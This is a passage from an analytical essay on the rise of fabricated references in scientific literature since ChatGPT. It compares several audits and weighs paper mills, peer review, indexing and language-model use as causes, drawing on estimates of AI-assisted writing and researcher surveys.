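The Lancet team tried a more direct comparison in its later preprint. It took 50 published passages that contained a fabricated reference, removed the reference and asked 26 language models to supply one. The models almost never reproduced the original. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

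The team considers this consistent with models inventing a new reference each time, and adds that it "does not establish a shared mechanism". Close matches would have been strong evidence that a model wrote the published fakes. Their absence is hard to interpret without knowing how much a model's invented references vary when it receives the same passage twice. If they vary a lot, even the model that wrote the original fake would fail to reproduce it.

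Editors face a similar difficulty with new manuscripts. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said in an interview that existing tools can't reliably recognise highly realistic AI-generated references (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, "Pressing the question of 'ghost references': a conversation with *The Lancet*'s deputy editor"). Editors can search a database to confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist, but not to find out who or what invented it.

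### Paper mills

Paper mills are the rival cause with the most evidence. The team found that the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines designed with AI and gut bacteria as markers of disease. Few surgeons work on all three, and the team considers the pattern consistent with a mill. Two authors could also have produced it by asking a chatbot for one paper after another.

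These 11 papers had about 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as the average affected paper in the audit. If they did come from a paper mill, finding only one or two fabricated references in a paper is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

Could paper mills have produced the whole rise? *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) summarises a *PNAS* study of organised scientific fraud, of which Richardson was first author. Richardson and colleagues gathered papers that experts had labelled as likely mill products. The yearly number of these papers had doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubled every 15 years.

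If the number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, it would have tripled between the middle of 2023 and the middle of the last quarter of 2025, a period of just under 2.4 years. The literature as a whole would have grown by about 12%, so suspected mill papers would have become 2.7 times as common among all papers. Even if mills had been responsible for every fabricated reference in 2023, the rate would have risen from 4 per 10,000 papers to about 11, whereas the audit found 51.3. To reach that rate through volume alone, mills would have had to double their output every seven or eight months.

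Steady doubling also doesn't produce a sudden change in growth rate. In the audit, fabricated citations stayed flat and then rose steeply, so paper mills could explain the rise only if their growth had sped up in 2024.

The estimate of 1.5 years is uncertain. Richardson acknowledges that the collection of suspected papers is biased across fields and years, and that there is no standard definition of a paper mill. According to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), the researchers think they have underestimated the problem because they rely on reported fraud. But if reporting improved, part of the measured growth would come from better detection.

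Retractions grew more slowly, by about 22% a year from 2000 to 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, they would increase 1.6-fold over the same 2.4 years. Retractions come almost three years after publication on average, so they are a poor guide to recent paper mill activity.

Besides producing more papers, mills might have begun to put more fabricated references into each one. To reach the audit's figure at Richardson's rate of growth, they would have needed almost five times as many per paper. They had little reason to do this before language models. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes manuscripts that mills probably assembled from templates, with ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms changed. It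 adds that mills often cite their own products. A mill that does this can use each place in a reference list to cite another of its papers, while a reference to a paper that doesn't exist adds to nobody's citation count. According to Ansorge, some mills fabricated references anyway.

The obvious explanation for a mill inventing more references is that it had started using a language model. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal's editor-in-chief writes that mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare their articles, which "are now also simply written by AI". In *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to the *PNAS* study, Singer (2025) says that mills and text-generating AI can now mass-produce passable manuscripts at a cost falling towards zero. Neither writer gives a figure for how many mill papers involve a language model.

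The paper mill and language model explanations overlap. Suppose a mill sells a paper on gut bacteria that ChatGPT wrote, with one invented reference. The paper exists because of the mill, but ChatGPT produced the false reference. If the mill's staff would otherwise have copied genuine references from PubMed, the model caused the fabrication. If they would have invented a reference themselves, the model saved them work but didn't add to the rise. A cheap model could also add to the rise by letting the mill sell ten papers where it used to sell one. The same reasoning applies to intentional misconduct, which the authors list separately, since a dishonest author can ask a chatbot to pad a reference list.

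Paper mills are an alternative to the authors' explanation only where they fabricated references without a language model, and the audit does not identify those references. The team could still estimate how many fabricated references came from mills of any kind, because mill papers tend to appear in clusters. Richardson and colleagues found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS One* had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. If mills produced most of the 2,810 affected papers, many of those papers should share authors, editors or journals, as the 11 surgical papers do. Those 11 are less than 1% of the papers affected in 2025, based on the audit's figure of one paper in 458.

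Topaz told Retraction Watch that the concentration of fabricated references in large open-access journals fits what others have observed about paper mills and weak peer review. Hurried authors using chatbots would produce the same concentration if they preferred those journals. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the least influential tenth of PMC journals and the lowest in the most influential tenth, but the rates did not fall steadily between the two. Paper mills that kept to a few weak journals would have produced a more lopsided pattern.

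### Weaker review and changes in indexing

Topaz also mentioned changes in peer review. If reviewers had caught most fake references in 2023 and then stopped catching them, the published rate would have risen with no change in what authors submitted. This can be tested with data from Zhao and colleagues, who traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PMC and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

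If worse reviewing explained the 12.8-fold rise, the share of fabricated references getting through would have had to climb to 85.3% from about 7% in 2023, when journals would have been stopping the other 93%. Journals that had been printing references to Van der Geer's non-existent article for years were surely not so vigilant. The 85.3% leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected, so the true share is lower, but even a much lower share would not change the conclusion.

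Changes in indexing could have affected the count in two ways. PMIDs may have been matched more leniently, which might conceivably have doubled the count but not raised it thirteenfold. PMC may also have taken in more papers from publishers with weak checks. The reported remarks about indexing contain no specific example of either change, but one can calculate how much the mix of journals would have had to change to explain the rise.

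In the extreme case, every paper comes either from the most selective journals or from the publisher with fourteen times their fabrication rate, and neither rate changes over time. If the publisher's share of papers rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would roughly double. A 12.8-fold rise would require its share to go from zero to about 91%, a shift that would have transformed PMC. The gap in fabrication rates between publishers may itself be partly a result of the rise, if authors who rely on chatbots favour some publishers over others. In that case, the journal mix explains even less of the rise.

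Zhao and colleagues add two reasons to doubt that indexing was the main cause. They matched titles against their own database, without needing PMIDs, and still found a steep rise in PMC. They also found a steep rise on the three preprint servers, which PMC's choice of journals does not affect. Indexing could still have made a smaller contribution, which the Lancet team could measure by following a fixed set of journals from 2023 to 2025 and counting only references whose PMIDs the publishers had supplied.

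## Audits that start before ChatGPT

The Lancet audit includes too few papers from before ChatGPT to show whether fabricated references were already becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues' data begin in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and cover about 111 million references in four collections: arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and a random tenth of recent papers in PMC.

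### How the excess method works

The team's program looked up each reference by its title. It first searched a combined copy of two open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were news articles and other non-academic sources, or had titles that software had extracted wrongly. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the non-academic entries and extracted the titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. The program then searched Google Scholar for these.

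Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated title can appear there because a paper cited it. If the program found no paper with a given title, it therefore accepted the title only if at least three citations or records mentioned it.

Some of the remaining unmatched references are real but obscure, badly garbled or translated from another language. Zhao and colleagues use the unmatched rate before ChatGPT as a measure of ordinary error, and treat any later excess over that rate as an estimate of hallucination. They don't try to pick out the real references.

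Suppose an archive takes in 10,000 references a month. In a typical month of 2021, a search finds no match for 8 of them. In August 2025, it finds no match for 35. If ordinary error has not changed, it still accounts for about 8, which leaves an excess of 27, or 0.27% of all references. The method therefore gives an estimate of 27 hallucinated references, 77% of the 35 unmatched ones, but can't identify them individually. If the archive had instead taken in 20,000 references that month, with 70 unmatched, the excess would still be 0.27%, but the estimated number of hallucinated references would be 54.

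The real calculation is a regression, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out as:

unmatched = α + ε(month) + γ(venue) + error

The left side is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if matched. The term ε is each month's excess over November 2022, and γ allows each cited journal or conference its own usual rate of unmatched references. Without γ, the unmatched rate could rise simply because authors had begun to cite more small journals that the catalogues cover badly. For PMC, the team also dropped references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many of the false alarms came from journals in other languages. This also removes fabricated references to invented journals, so it probably makes the estimate too low.

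The method depends on ordinary error staying constant, but it may have risen in recent papers. A real paper from 2025 has had less time than one from 2020 to enter the catalogues or collect three mentions in Google Scholar. Recent papers cite more of these new works, so the unmatched rate could rise towards the end of the data even if nobody fabricated citations.

A manual check makes this unlikely to be a large problem. Eight students searched the web, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four, the share they judged nonexistent matched the regression's estimate to within the margin of error, which is up to about ten percentage points for a sample of 100. For the years before ChatGPT, the team says only that the unmatched references it inspected were edge cases, such as formatting faults and works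 missing from the catalogues. It gives no count from those years, which would have shown how many references people were inventing without a language model.

The title search also misses some fabrications. It accepts a match if the longer of two titles begins or ends with the shorter one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes a reference to a real paper on a method called Self-Refine. The reference lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title, but the search would probably accept it.

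### Level until late 2022, then rising

In all four collections, the unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. It rose in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| | Papers examined | References | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
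| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The flat stretch is the most useful evidence here about cause, because it makes it unlikely that the rise the Lancet team found had begun years earlier.

The PMC count must refer to the whole archive, because the sample contains about 5,200 papers a month, and 0.27% of their references would be only about 700. PMC has one of the lower rates but accounts for 64% of the August total because it is so large.

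SSRN's rate is several times higher than the others. The server has recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, partly through partnerships with journals, including *The Lancet*. Zhao and colleagues still found the rise when they restricted the data to social science.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They multiplied each month's excess by the number of references, fitted an exponential curve to the results and used it to estimate the months after August. The total is therefore approximate, because it assumes that growth continued. It also covers only what the collections published. In 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, they found an excess of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers.

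These data can't confirm that the rise was twelvefold, because the excess is defined as zero in November 2022 and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a multiple.

### Why two audits of PMC differ by a factor of twenty

The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so it found roughly 0.013% of them to be fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for PMC, which is about twenty times as high. For August 2025 alone, they estimate twice as many fabricated references as the 4,046 that the Lancet team found in more than three years of papers.

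The references that the Lancet team left out could explain most of this gap. The team checked only 77% of the references in its papers. For 0.27% to be right for all references, about 1.1% of the unchecked ones, or one in ninety, would have to be fabricated. These would make up 26 of every 27 fabricated references. That share is high but plausible, because most fabricated references probably never get a PMID.

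Which references the team set aside is somewhat unclear. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and describes the 97.1 million checked references as having a DOI or a PMID, whereas HealthDay mentions only PMIDs. If a DOI was enough for a reference to be checked, the team probably checked more fabricated references, because a language model can supply a DOI along with a title. The missing identifiers would then explain less of the gap.

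The Lancet team's filters must also explain some of the gap. One filter was a Google Scholar search. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them have multiplied since 2024. If the Lancet team's program counted such entries as matches, it would have cleared some fabricated references. But the filters would have had to discard 19 of every 20 fakes to produce the whole gap, which seems too many.

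The excess might also include references that are not fabricated, though the hand check suggests there are few. If only 67% of the 35 unmatched references in the example above were fabricated, instead of 77%, the excess would fall from 27 to about 23 per 10,000, and the gap between the audits would still be more than seventeenfold.

The PMC estimate by Zhao and colleagues is therefore probably much closer to the true number of fabricated references, and the Lancet count is a small and unusual sample of them. The Lancet count would double if the share of fakes the team could detect rose from one in 27 to two in 27, so the twelvefold figure is uncertain. The rise itself is real, because the title search also found a steep increase.

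### Many papers with a few fakes each

The rise could have come from a few papers whose reference lists were mostly invented, or from many papers with one or two fakes among genuine references. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues grouped papers by the proportion of their references that were unmatched. The table shows how much each group's share of all papers grew, in percentage points.

| | Up to 10% of references unmatched | Half or more unmatched |
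|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3.615 | 0.102 |
| bioRxiv | 1.462 | 0.172 |
| SSRN | 7.373 | 2.016 |
| PMC | 1.430 | 0.018 |

In PMC, the share of papers that were lightly affected rose about eighty times as much as the share that were heavily affected, which rose by only one paper in every 5,600. SSRN is the exception, because papers whose references are mostly unmatched increased noticeably there. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few bad actors can't explain the rise. They think language models suggest both real and invented references, and that authors use some of them without checking.

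The typical affected paper may still contain more than one or two fakes. At about 51 references a paper, an excess of 0.27% is about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. The share of PMC papers with any unmatched reference seems to have grown by roughly two percentage points, which would mean an average of about seven fakes per newly affected paper. The true average is probably lower, because the 0.27% comes from a single month near the peak and the paper counts probably cover a longer period. Papers with between a tenth and half of their references unmatched, which the table leaves out, may account for a large part of the total.

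The Lancet audit found only one or two fabricated references in 91% of affected papers, but a paper with one may well have several more that the audit couldn't detect. If a paper has seven fakes and the audit can detect one in 27, the paper will appear in the audit about a quarter of the time, usually with a single fake. If two papers in 100 had that many fakes, the audit would list about one in 200, not far from the one in 277 it found in early 2026.

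The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers, so the rise can't be explained by paper mills flooding PMC with papers whose references are nearly all made up. Mills could still be using language models to produce papers with a few invented references in each, and those papers would look just like the work of careless authors who used a chatbot.

Information about authors is only slightly more helpful. In PMC, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 27.4% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, but most of this gap had closed by 2025. Inexperienced researchers who start using a language model would be expected to increase their output suddenly, but so would researchers who start buying papers. Hallucination rates also fall sharply as the number of authors grows. This is weak evidence against paper mills as an explanation, since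 a mill that sells places on author lists has a reason to make the lists long.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found a more concentrated pattern: of the 13 fabricated references it identified in 50 AI survey papers, 11 were in two papers. A sample of 50 papers is weak evidence about the literature as a whole, but it shows that heavily affected papers exist outside SSRN.

### Audits of computer science with checks by hand

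In several smaller audits of computer science papers, people checked suspicious references individually. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language research in 2024 and 2025. Their program flagged 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, that mentioned those conferences or arXiv and had no close match in the databases. They then checked these papers by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fake in each.

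The audit found 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of all papers with a fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. At the last of the six meetings, in late 2025, it was 3.7%.

This audit has no data from before ChatGPT, but it allows a rough test of the excess method. Unmatched references rose from 0.44% of all references in 2024 to 0.63% in 2025, an increase of less than half. At the 2024 rate, there would have been about 1,960 unmatched references in 2025, but there were 2,804, an excess of about 840. The 295 papers with a confirmed fake, nearly all of them from 2025, contained at least 750 unmatched references. Some of the 750 may not be fabricated, but the excess and the hand check give similar numbers. The comparison also shows how ordinary matching errors can make a very steep rise in fabricated references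 look modest.

The second audit does start before ChatGPT. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) studied 113,588 references in computing education research published from 2021 to April 2026. They selected 464 suspicious references and searched for each by hand. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid publication record and it contained provably false details, such as page numbers that don't exist in the proceedings it names.

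Thirty references from 14 papers met this standard, and all 14 papers were published in 2025 or 2026. Even if half the papers examined came from those two years, which is a generous assumption, the probability that all 14 would fall there by chance is about one in 16,000. At the field's main conference, hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Only 13 of the 30 appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false authors or other details, so an audit that compares titles would have missed them. Most of the suspicious references turned out not to be fabricated. Some were correct in the published paper and garbled only in the publisher's database.

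In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller rise. They examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025, and checked all 2,530 suspicious references by hand. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% every year through 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. By the excess method, slightly less than half of the affected papers in 2025 are beyond the number expected from earlier years.

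Xu and colleagues found many invalid references from before ChatGPT, while the computing education audit found none before 2025. The main reason is probably that Xu and colleagues counted any reference they couldn't trace, as well as real papers cited under a badly wrong title. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. They found the same mistake in the citation that the website OpenReview offers for copying, so authors may have pasted it in. A harder case to explain is a 2022 security paper that cites a study called "Heimdallr", with no authors listed, from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such study. Untraceable references did exist before ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that the citing authors made them up.

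*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a higher count, with about one in twenty papers at two leading conferences, one on AI and one on security, containing at least two likely hallucinated references in 2025. Its definition includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists, which partly explains the difference from Xu and colleagues. The software it used, RefChecker, may also produce false alarms. When Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker on 104 references, it flagged 32 of the 33 faulty ones and 36 of the 71 good ones. The conference audit must have been much stricter about what it counted, since in most cases it classed fewer than 1% of references as hallucinated, but the test is still a reason to give more weight to the audits that people checked by hand.

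The rise came late in these fields as well. AI researchers had access to ChatGPT from the start, yet Xu and colleagues found no increase at AI conferences until 2025. They suggest that chatbots had little effect at first and that the change came with AI agents, programs that can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision, but they have no data on which tools the authors used. The delay fits the idea that how people used language models mattered more than when the models became available.

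### What a before-and-after comparison can't settle

The comparison with earlier years is much stronger evidence for language models as the cause than the Lancet audit alone. Any other explanation would have to account for a rate that stayed flat for almost three years, then rose in physics preprints, law papers and peer-reviewed medicine at about the same time. Paper mills don't explain this pattern well, because their customers mostly want journal articles and have less to gain from preprints.

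But ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so there is no group of researchers without it to serve as a control. The excess therefore includes unmatched references from every cause that grew after November 2022. If paper mills began to invent more references by hand in 2024, those count as hallucinations in the estimate. If better software reduced ordinary errors over the same period, the true number of hallucinated references is higher than the excess.

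The estimate also doesn't show how any particular reference got into a paper. Sakai and colleagues warn against immediately blaming AI for a fabricated reference, because the author may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. A researcher who has never used a chatbot could copy a reference that a language model invented for somebody else. The model would still be the original cause, but the paper would contain no other trace of it.

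A stronger test would compare papers published at the same time whose authors relied on language models to different degrees. If language models caused the rise, papers with more machine-written text should have more fabricated references.

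## Whether fake references follow the spread of AI-assisted writing

To compare papers in this way, researchers need to measure how much authors relied on language models, which authors rarely disclose. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) found that only 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 indexed in Web of Science visibly disclosed using one. Researchers therefore estimate use from words that language models favour, such as "crucial" and "delves", which have become much more common in papers since ChatGPT's release.

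### Estimating AI use from ordinary words

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) give the most useful estimate for biomedicine in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*. They examined 1,194,287 English-language papers published from 2017 to 2025 in PMC's Open Access Subset, the collection that the Lancet team audited. They started from 379 marker words, none tied to a particular subject, whose use in PubMed abstracts had jumped by 2024. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025 to estimate how many papers would contain the word if nobody used a language model.

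In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend line predicted 33%. A model must therefore have edited at least 17% of abstracts. The true share is higher, because some edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

To allow for this, suppose that every abstract edited by a model contains "these". The 50 abstracts in every 100 that lack the word must then all be the work of people writing without a model. Such people leave the word out 67% of the time, so there must be about 75 of their abstracts in every 100, and a model edited the other 25. The general formula is:

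AI-assisted share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For "these", this gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 0.25. This is a minimum, because if models sometimes leave the word out, they must have edited more abstracts to produce the same rise.

Counting papers that contain a single word gives a minimum well below the true share of papers that a model edited, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. If the set has enough words, almost every paper that a model edited will contain one, and the minimum will be close to the true share. They chose the set that gave the highest minimum without too large a statistical error. In simulated data with a known share, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

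They estimate that 19% of full papers in PMC showed signs of AI assistance in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. They count a paper as AI-assisted whether a model wrote all of it or only polished one paragraph.

These estimates depend heavily on the straight line. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words, and 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimate from this set, that 68% of papers were AI-assisted, implies that about 84% would have contained at least one of the words without AI. If people had changed their own habits enough to raise that figure to 88%, the estimate would drop to 58%. Some writers may have picked up the style of chatbots, while others avoid words that have become notorious. Academic prose was also changing before ChatGPT. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) found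 that papers began to resemble other recent papers more closely in 2021.

Gray's estimate is much lower, at 12% of papers in all fields in 2024. It counts only papers with at least two of eight marker words, so it misses many that were lightly edited. It also uses the simple excess, which gives 17% rather than 25% for the word "these". Surveys fit the higher figures better. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one from the summer of 2023 in which 22% of 2,165 PubMed authors reported using a chatbot to write or edit manuscripts.

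Estimates of AI use differ less on its growth than on its level. Siler applied a different method to papers from four large publishers and estimated that AI use rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. That is a 4.8-fold rise, compared with 4.1-fold in PMC over the same two years.

### Fabricated references grew faster than AI use

Dividing the fabrication rate by the share of AI-assisted papers gives a rough comparison. This assumes that every fabricated reference came from an AI-assisted paper. Neither Holzwarth and colleagues nor the Lancet team combined the two sets of figures.

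| | 2023 | All of 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with signs of AI assistance | 19% | 77% | 89% |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | about 33 | 51.3 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 AI-assisted papers | about 21 | about 43 | about 58 |

The last column combines AI use in December with the fabrication rate for October to December. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, AI use grew about 4.7 times and the fabrication rate 12.8 times, so the average AI-assisted paper came to contain about 2.7 times as many fabricated references. If fabricated references had grown only as fast as AI use, the rate would have reached about 19 per 10,000 papers.

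Both sets of figures use publication dates, so publication delays can't explain the difference. The comparison is also evidence that slow adoption doesn't fully explain the late rise. It could do so only if about one paper in fifty involved a model in late 2023, but the estimate for that year is nearly one in five.

The factor of 2.7 is uncertain, mainly because the 2023 estimate of AI use has a standard error of five percentage points. If the true share was between 9% and 29%, the factor is between 1.3 and 4.2. The factor also depends on how fabrication is measured. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose 6.2-fold between the full years 2023 and 2025. That is only 1.5 times as much as AI use rose, and the error in the 2023 estimate could account for the difference. If fabricated references became twice as likely to carry a PMID, the real rise in fabrication was only 6.4-fold,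 and the factor falls to 1.4.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Some of the fabricated references in 2023 must have had nothing to do with language models. If these made up 2 of the 4 per 10,000 papers and stayed at that level, the remaining number per AI-assisted paper rose more than fivefold.

The two samples also differ because Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections, or their equivalents, which excludes most narrative reviews. Gray cites a study that found signs of AI use to be more common in reviews than in other papers in most fields, and the Lancet team found more fabrication in reviews. AI use in the Lancet sample was therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests. This would distort the comparison over time only if the gap between reviews and other papers changed.

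### More machine-written text in each paper

If AI-assisted papers did become more likely to contain fabricated references, the simplest explanation is that models wrote more of each paper. Holzwarth and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They tested random 255-word passages, so that they could compare long and short sections fairly. The share of passages with signs of AI assistance rose 5.7-fold, from 7% in 2023 to 40% in December 2025. In Discussion sections, which cite a lot of earlier work to compare results with it, the share rose 6.8-fold, from 10% to 68%. That increase is larger than the growth in AI-assisted papers, but only about half the 12.8-fold rise in fabrication.

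Gray's data suggest that heavy use grew even faster. Biomedical and clinical papers containing at least two of the eight words became 30% more common in 2023 and another 62% more common in 2024. The increase over the 2022 level was therefore about 3.7 times as large in 2024 as in 2023, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues found 2.7 times as many papers with any AI assistance. But a chatbot may have contributed only wording to a paper that contains two of these words. The method also misses authors who get every reference from a chatbot and then write the text themselves.

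### Polishing text and looking for papers

Surveys can show whether researchers moved from polishing their English with chatbots to asking them for literature. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024, most of them in January. Of these, 49% used language models at least occasionally to seek information, and 45% to edit text. Seeking information was therefore already as common as editing that winter. Papers written then would have begun to appear around mid-2024, when the rise in fabricated references steepened.

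That fits a change in habits around the end of 2023, but it doesn't show that fewer researchers searched this way at the start of 2023. The 2023 surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues list don't show it either, because they report only uses that would alter a paper's text. The sample used by Liao and colleagues is also a weakness. They emailed 107,346 authors, and about 1.6% clicked through to the survey. Of those who gave a field, 40% worked in computer science and only 15% in biology or medicine.

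Using AI to polish writing also became more common. In a survey of 1,043 researchers that the publisher Wiley released in 2025, 38% used AI for proofreading and editing and 40% for translation. In Wiley's next survey, from mid-2025, more than 70% used it for writing assistance of some kind, according to Holzwarth and colleagues. Wiley's announcement of the later survey, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, reports that use for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62% in a year, but doesn't give separate figures for searching and writing.

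*Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025) did separate them. It found that 61% used AI to find and summarise research, 51% for literature reviews and 38% to draft papers or reports. These must be percentages of the AI users, because only 58% of respondents used AI at all, so about 35% of all respondents used it to find and summarise research. Summarising was much less common in a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, also listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper but only 8% to summarise other papers and 8% to write a first draft.

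These surveys differ too much in their questions and samples to establish a shift from polishing text with AI to searching for literature with it. They do show that enough researchers search with AI to produce thousands of fabricated references, even if very few fail to check what they find. In Wiley's survey, 80% used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and 25% used AI research assistants. None of the reported results shows how many respondents had put a reference into a paper without looking it up. Concern about inaccuracy and hallucination rose from 51% to 64% between Wiley's two surveys, which should have made authors more careful.

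### Fields and papers with more AI writing

Comparing fields or papers from the same period can partly separate the effect of language models from that of other things that grew after 2022. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the abstracts of all the arXiv papers in their audit and found that subfields with more AI use had higher rates of hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.441, so differences in estimated AI use account for about 19% of the variation in these rates between subfields. The true relationship may well be stronger, because it is hard to tell from an abstract where an author found the references.

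They also found that individual manuscripts with stronger signs of AI writing contained more hallucinated references. This is more direct evidence, but if the comparison pools fields, part of the correlation reflects the difference between subfields.

Other comparisons between fields are less clear. Zhao and colleagues found especially high hallucination rates in computer science and the social sciences, and say that AI-assisted writing is particularly common in both. Gray's figures support this only for computer science, where papers with two of the eight marker words were 2.9 times as common in 2024 as before ChatGPT. In law, history and philosophy they were only 1.3 times as common, and the increase was generally small in the social sciences. Some of the mismatch may arise because Zhao and colleagues measured social science in SSRN preprints, while Gray looked at journals, some of which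 publish slowly. Social scientists may also use chatbots more to find sources than to write.

Xu and colleagues found that almost the same share of papers had an invalid reference at AI conferences (1.08%) as at security conferences (1.01%). But those figures pool the years 2020 to 2025, so they mostly cover papers from before the rise.

The correlations come from arXiv, not biomedical journals. Comparing countries would be a good test for biomedicine because their AI use differs widely. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of papers from South Korea and 82% from China showed signs of AI assistance in 2025, but only 28% from the UK. If every kind of AI use carried the same risk, South Korean papers should contain about three times as many fabricated references as British ones. But Liao and colleagues found that researchers who aren't native English speakers use language models more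 for editing, with no such difference for other uses. The gap between South Korea and the UK may therefore come mostly from editing. Similar fabrication rates in the two countries would then suggest that fabricated references come from searching for literature with a chatbot.

### Haste, inexperience and earlier habits

AI writing and fabricated references could also occur together because the same authors are prone to both. Papers with hallucinated references tend to have few authors and less experienced ones. Their last authors had fewer earlier publications, by 27.4% in PMC and by much more on the preprint servers (62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv and 73.2% on SSRN).

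Newer researchers use AI more. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that about 48% of those with less than three years' experience often use it to gather information and edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with twenty years or more. The difference is fairly small, so inexperience probably matters in other ways too. A newcomer is less likely to notice that a plausible title is unfamiliar, and a sole author has no co-author who might notice.

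Inexperienced authors may have been careless with references before 2022 too, and Zhao and colleagues designed their analysis so that this alone would not link inexperience to hallucination. They give each unmatched reference a probability of being hallucinated, based on the month. All unmatched references from before ChatGPT count as ordinary errors, which shows what kind of author usually makes them. The analysis links a trait to hallucination only if the trait is more pronounced than those errors would predict.

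Haste is harder to rule out, because it may have increased. In Elsevier's survey, 68% of researchers said the pressure to publish was greater than two or three years before, and only 45% said they had enough time for research. However, a hurried author without a chatbot has little reason to invent a title, since copying a reference from another paper is quicker. A hurried author who uses a chatbot may not check the references it produces. Haste therefore probably affects how many chatbot-generated fake references get published, rather than being a separate source of them.

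Fraud is a more serious problem for these correlations. Gray cites a study that found marker words were more common in papers that journals later retracted. A paper mill might use a chatbot to write the prose and have its staff make up the references. AI writing and fabricated references would then appear together even though the chatbot made up none of the references.

Authors' earlier citation habits may also matter. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors from 2023 to September 2026 and found that signs of AI use in their abstracts were related to how they had used earlier research. Authors who took up AI may therefore already have cited differently from those who did not.

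Another result from Zhao and colleagues supports a direct role for language models. They took papers with hallucinated references and compared the genuine references in them with those in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. The genuine references that appeared alongside hallucinated ones also favoured prolific and highly cited researchers, as we would expect if a chatbot had suggested both. But newcomers may also rely on famous names, so the comparison would be more convincing if it were between authors of equal experience.

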